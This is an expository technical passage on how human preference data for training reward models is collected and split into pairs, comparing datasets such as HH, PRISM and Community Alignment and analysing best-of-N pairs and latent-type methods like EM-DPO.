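When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in several closely related pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their penalties. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. But the loss is still a sum of penalties for separate pairs, so the scores that minimise it depend only on how often each response beats each of the others.

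### What the split discards

Splitting rankings into anonymous pairs can hide opposed tastes. If half of a population ranks three answers from shortest to longest and the other half ranks them from longest to shortest, nobody puts the medium answer first. The pairs don't show this, because each one splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common.

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses no information if each pair keeps a number that identifies its ranking. Anyone can then rebuild the ranking, since the top response wins all its pairs, the next wins all but one, and so on. An annotator number stored with the prompt works too, as long as nobody ranks the same prompt twice. Unlike a ranking number, it also links a person's rankings of different prompts, so it preserves the evidence about tastes that extend across prompts.

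Splitting does more damage when people only pick a favourite, because recording the favourite as beating each of the others distorts the win rates. In the population above, the medium answer would lose every recorded pair, although it would win half of its direct comparisons. Correcting this error requires a record of the full choice set.

Ouyang and colleagues evidently recorded who ranked what, because they divided their labelers into five groups and tested whether a reward model trained on four groups could predict the preferences of the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6 percent on the group left out and 72.4 percent on the groups it was trained on. The small gap suggests that the groups had similar preferences, but the researchers had chosen the labelers partly because they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, and had given them detailed instructions.

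Forty people are also too few to estimate correlations across a population. Even if a researcher knew their exact tastes, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.16.

### Open datasets

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones, HH and PRISM. HH contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and records their demographic details.

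| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Responses per choice | 2 | Up to 4 | 4 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with ten or more annotators | 0 | 0 | 2,582 |
| Links choices to a person | No | Yes | Yes |

HH has the typical format, and 28 of its 115 annotators produced most of its labels. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, contains judgements by AI systems, so it provides no direct evidence about how people differ.

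PRISM links each person's choices, but participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same responses. A researcher would need a common description of the responses, such as embeddings, to compare one person's tastes with another's. In the first turn of a conversation, the responses come from a pool of 21 language models, but later responses all come from the model the participant preferred in that turn. People's tastes therefore affect which responses they see, which violates one of the conditions for recovering tastes from choices among three or more answers.

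Community Alignment comes closest to the data needed to fit the correlated probit. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected it in 2025 in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked one of four responses in each turn and were instructed to rely on their own opinions. Everyone began with prompts the researchers had written, so many people judged the same four responses. They then wrote their own prompts.

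Researchers still split these four-way choices into pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this in their training experiments, though the choices came from an AI judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which looks for the origins of sycophancy in preference data, split 3,144 English choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs. The chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7 percent. Since each decision supplies three pairs, treating them as independent could make the results look up to 1.7 times as precise as they are.

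The paper also finds that, in the original sets, the chosen response was the single most agreeable of the four only 4.8 percent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sets had a single most agreeable response, because random picking would choose that response in a quarter of those sets.

### Responses that differ enough

Neither model can learn about a difference in taste, even from a full record of choices, if the responses on offer don't vary in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer comfort that draws on their faith and others secular comfort, but a dataset can't reveal this if every response is secular.

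Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output raised the share to 60 percent. Three of the four responses in the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation come from this method, and the fourth is a default response from Meta's Llama model.

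The choice of responses had a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM prompts as a person who favours traditional values might, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the labels by direct preference optimisation. When all the responses came from ordinary sampling of one model, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 56 percent with PRISM's own responses from 21 models, and to 81 percent with deliberately varied responses. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the test shows whether a model can learn this preference from the data, not how many people hold it.

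### A survey with the same four responses for everyone

Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey with a simpler design. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the five countries, and each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Everyone who saw a given prompt chose among the same four responses: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one and a default response from Llama. About 5,000 people therefore judged each prompt, and about 1,600 judged both prompts in any given pair, which is enough to estimate directly how a choice on one prompt relates to a choice on another.

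The main analysis depends on IIA, although the paper does not use that term. Americans picked the default response 61 percent of the time, and the analysis drops those choices and treats the rest as though people had chosen from just three responses. This is correct under IIA. But the default usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so it often competed with a similar response, as in the red bus and blue bus example.

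Suppose, with invented numbers, that 61 people out of 100 pick a secular default and 13 pick each of the other three responses, which are secular, balanced and traditional. If the default choices are left out, people appear evenly divided among those three. But if 41 of the 61 would otherwise have picked the secular response, 15 the balanced one and 5 the traditional one, a choice among only those three would have given 54, 28 and 18. When Zhang and colleagues put the default choices back in, people's preferences shifted towards self-expression values but still varied widely within each country. Their conclusion that people disagree is therefore more reliable than their estimates of how many hold each view.

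Four-way choices alone would not be enough to fit an unrestricted correlated probit to each prompt, because they give only three independent choice proportions and the model has eight free parameters for four responses. A future survey could provide enough data by showing some people only two or three of the responses. Four responses form 11 sets of two or more, so with 5,000 people per prompt, about 450 could judge each set. The same survey would test IIA directly.

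### Pairs made from the best of N responses

Many developers create pairs by best-of-N sampling. They generate $N$ responses, have a person or an AI judge pick the best, pair it with either the worst response or a random one of the others, and discard the rest.

A pair made from the best of three responses and one of the others contains less information than a best-of-three record, because it omits the third response. It also differs from an ordinary pairwise choice, because the winner had to beat the omitted response too. In the population that ranks answers by length, pairing the best of the three with the worst would always pair a short answer with a long one and leave out the medium one. Keeping the medium answer in the record would give the complete ranking, since the judge has already picked the best and the worst.

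Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward Bradley-Terry learns from such pairs. They assume that one true reward determines which response is best, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Let $F(y)$ be the share of generated responses that are no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that are strictly worse. The best of $N$ responses is $y$ if all $N$ are no better than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so if there are no ties in reward

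$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Pukdee and colleagues first consider a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the generator. The winner and loser are then independent, which their earlier paper showed is exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. The learned reward is the logarithm of how common a response is among winners relative to how common it is among generated responses. If each individual response is rare, this simplifies to

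$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

This reward ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between scores depend on the generator and on $N$. A response better than 90 percent of the others scores 0.59 above the median response when $N=2$ and 1.76 above it when $N=4$, no matter how much people care about the difference. Going from three candidates to five doubles every gap, which affects the language model's later training in the same way as halving $\tau$.

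In the pairs that developers use, the winner and loser come from the same set of candidates, so they are not independent. The better response in each pair always wins, and widening the gap between its score and the loser's always reduces the loss, so no best fit exists unless the scores are limited. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with a limit, the fit approaches the one for independent rejected responses as $N$ grows. The error falls at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst candidate.

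### Best-of-N pairs when people disagree

Assuming a single true reward excludes the populations that the correlated probit describes, but the simplified case is easy to extend to them. Suppose a random person picks their favorite of the $N$ responses, and let $F_h(y)$ be the share of generated responses that person $h$ likes no more than $y$. The learned reward is then the logarithm of the population average of $F_h(y)^{N-1}$, plus a constant. For $N=2$, this reward ranks responses by Borda count, as ordinary pairwise data do. For larger $N$, it gives more weight to people who like a response very much.

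Half the population might rank a divisive response above 95 percent of the alternatives and the other half above only 10 percent, while everyone ranks another response above 60 percent.

| $N$ | Average of $F_h^{N-1}$, divisive response | Average of $F_h^{N-1}$, response everyone quite likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The broadly acceptable response has the higher reward when $N$ is 2, and the divisive one has the higher reward when $N$ is 3 or more. A developer who increases $N$ to get better winners could therefore change which kind of response the reward model scores higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

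Pukdee and colleagues base their advice on choosing $N$ on efficiency rather than disagreement. A larger $N$ makes each label more informative but concentrates the data on comparisons with the best responses. In a test with real prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ produced a reward model as accurate as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated responses. An existing reward model supplied all the labels in this test, so there was no disagreement for a larger $N$ to distort.

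### Simulated users with hidden types

Chidambaram and colleagues used language-model data to test whether three-way choices help separate groups with different preferences. Their method, EM-DPO, assumes a small number of user types. It alternates between estimating the probability that each user belongs to each type and training a separate language model for each type, with users weighted by those probabilities. EM-DPO is therefore a mixed logit with latent classes rather than a correlated probit.

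The first dataset consists of 990 short personality descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy", each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. The researchers simulated three types of user by assigning weights to the traits. The first two types, each 30 percent of users, have exactly opposite weights, so their preferences cancel out in pairwise data. The third type makes up 40 percent. Each user made one choice, from either two or three descriptions, with logistic errors.

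The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column weights the types by their share of users.

| Method | First type | Second type | Third type | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained with the true types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| Clustering by text, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
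| Clustering by text, pairs | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |

Three-way choices helped EM-DPO with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but its accuracy remained far below what is possible when the types are known. It was also less accurate than a single model for the third type. Its overall lead over the single model was 2.4 points, and the paper reports no standard errors. Some of that gain may reflect extra data, since a three-way choice rules out two alternatives instead of one.

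These accuracies also depend on knowing which of the trained models suits each type. The researchers gave each type the model that did best on that type's evaluation data. In practice, a single choice reveals little about a user's type.

For the second dataset, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They simulated 1,500 training users and drew each user's answers to 32 questions at random from their country's poll results. Weighted by the countries' shares of users, accuracy was 74.2 percent for EM-DPO and 73.9 percent for a single model. Even models trained with the true countries reached only 74.8 percent, so there was little to gain from identifying the groups. Real people's answers might be easier to predict, because a person's views on religion may be related to their views on the army, whereas simulated users from the same country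 differ only by chance.

The researchers also combined the separate models into one meant to limit the worst regret, which is the most reward any group loses by not having its own model. On the polls, the worst regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on everyone's choices. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

### A test with existing data

These experiments use neither human choosers nor a correlated probit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fit a correlated probit to human choices, but the choices were about sushi, jokes and films. The mean-and-variance reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues is a probit for language-model responses, but it treats the responses' utilities as independent.

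Community Alignment would allow a direct test. Its 2,582 shared prompts have more than 10,000 responses between them, which is far too many for an unrestricted covariance matrix. If ten people judged each prompt and the researchers assigned them at random, any two prompts would probably have no annotator in common. A low-rank probit with embeddings avoids this problem because it combines evidence from all prompts. That evidence would include about 4 million pairs of choices by the same person, since half of the annotators made at least 67 choices.

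A researcher could set aside some of the annotators and fit a logit, a mixed logit with a few classes, and the low-rank probit to the others' original four-way choices, using the same embeddings for all three. The researcher would then give each model a few choices by one of the annotators set aside and use it to predict that person's choices on other prompts. The first turns on shared prompts would make the cleanest test, because annotators wrote all the later prompts themselves. The researcher should score the predicted probabilities rather than count correct guesses.

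Shuffling the annotator numbers within each country and refitting would help test whether the probit's advantage over the logit comes from stable personal tastes. The shuffle breaks the links between one person's choices but leaves the responses and their overall popularity unchanged. If the advantage remained after the shuffle, it would have to come from something else.
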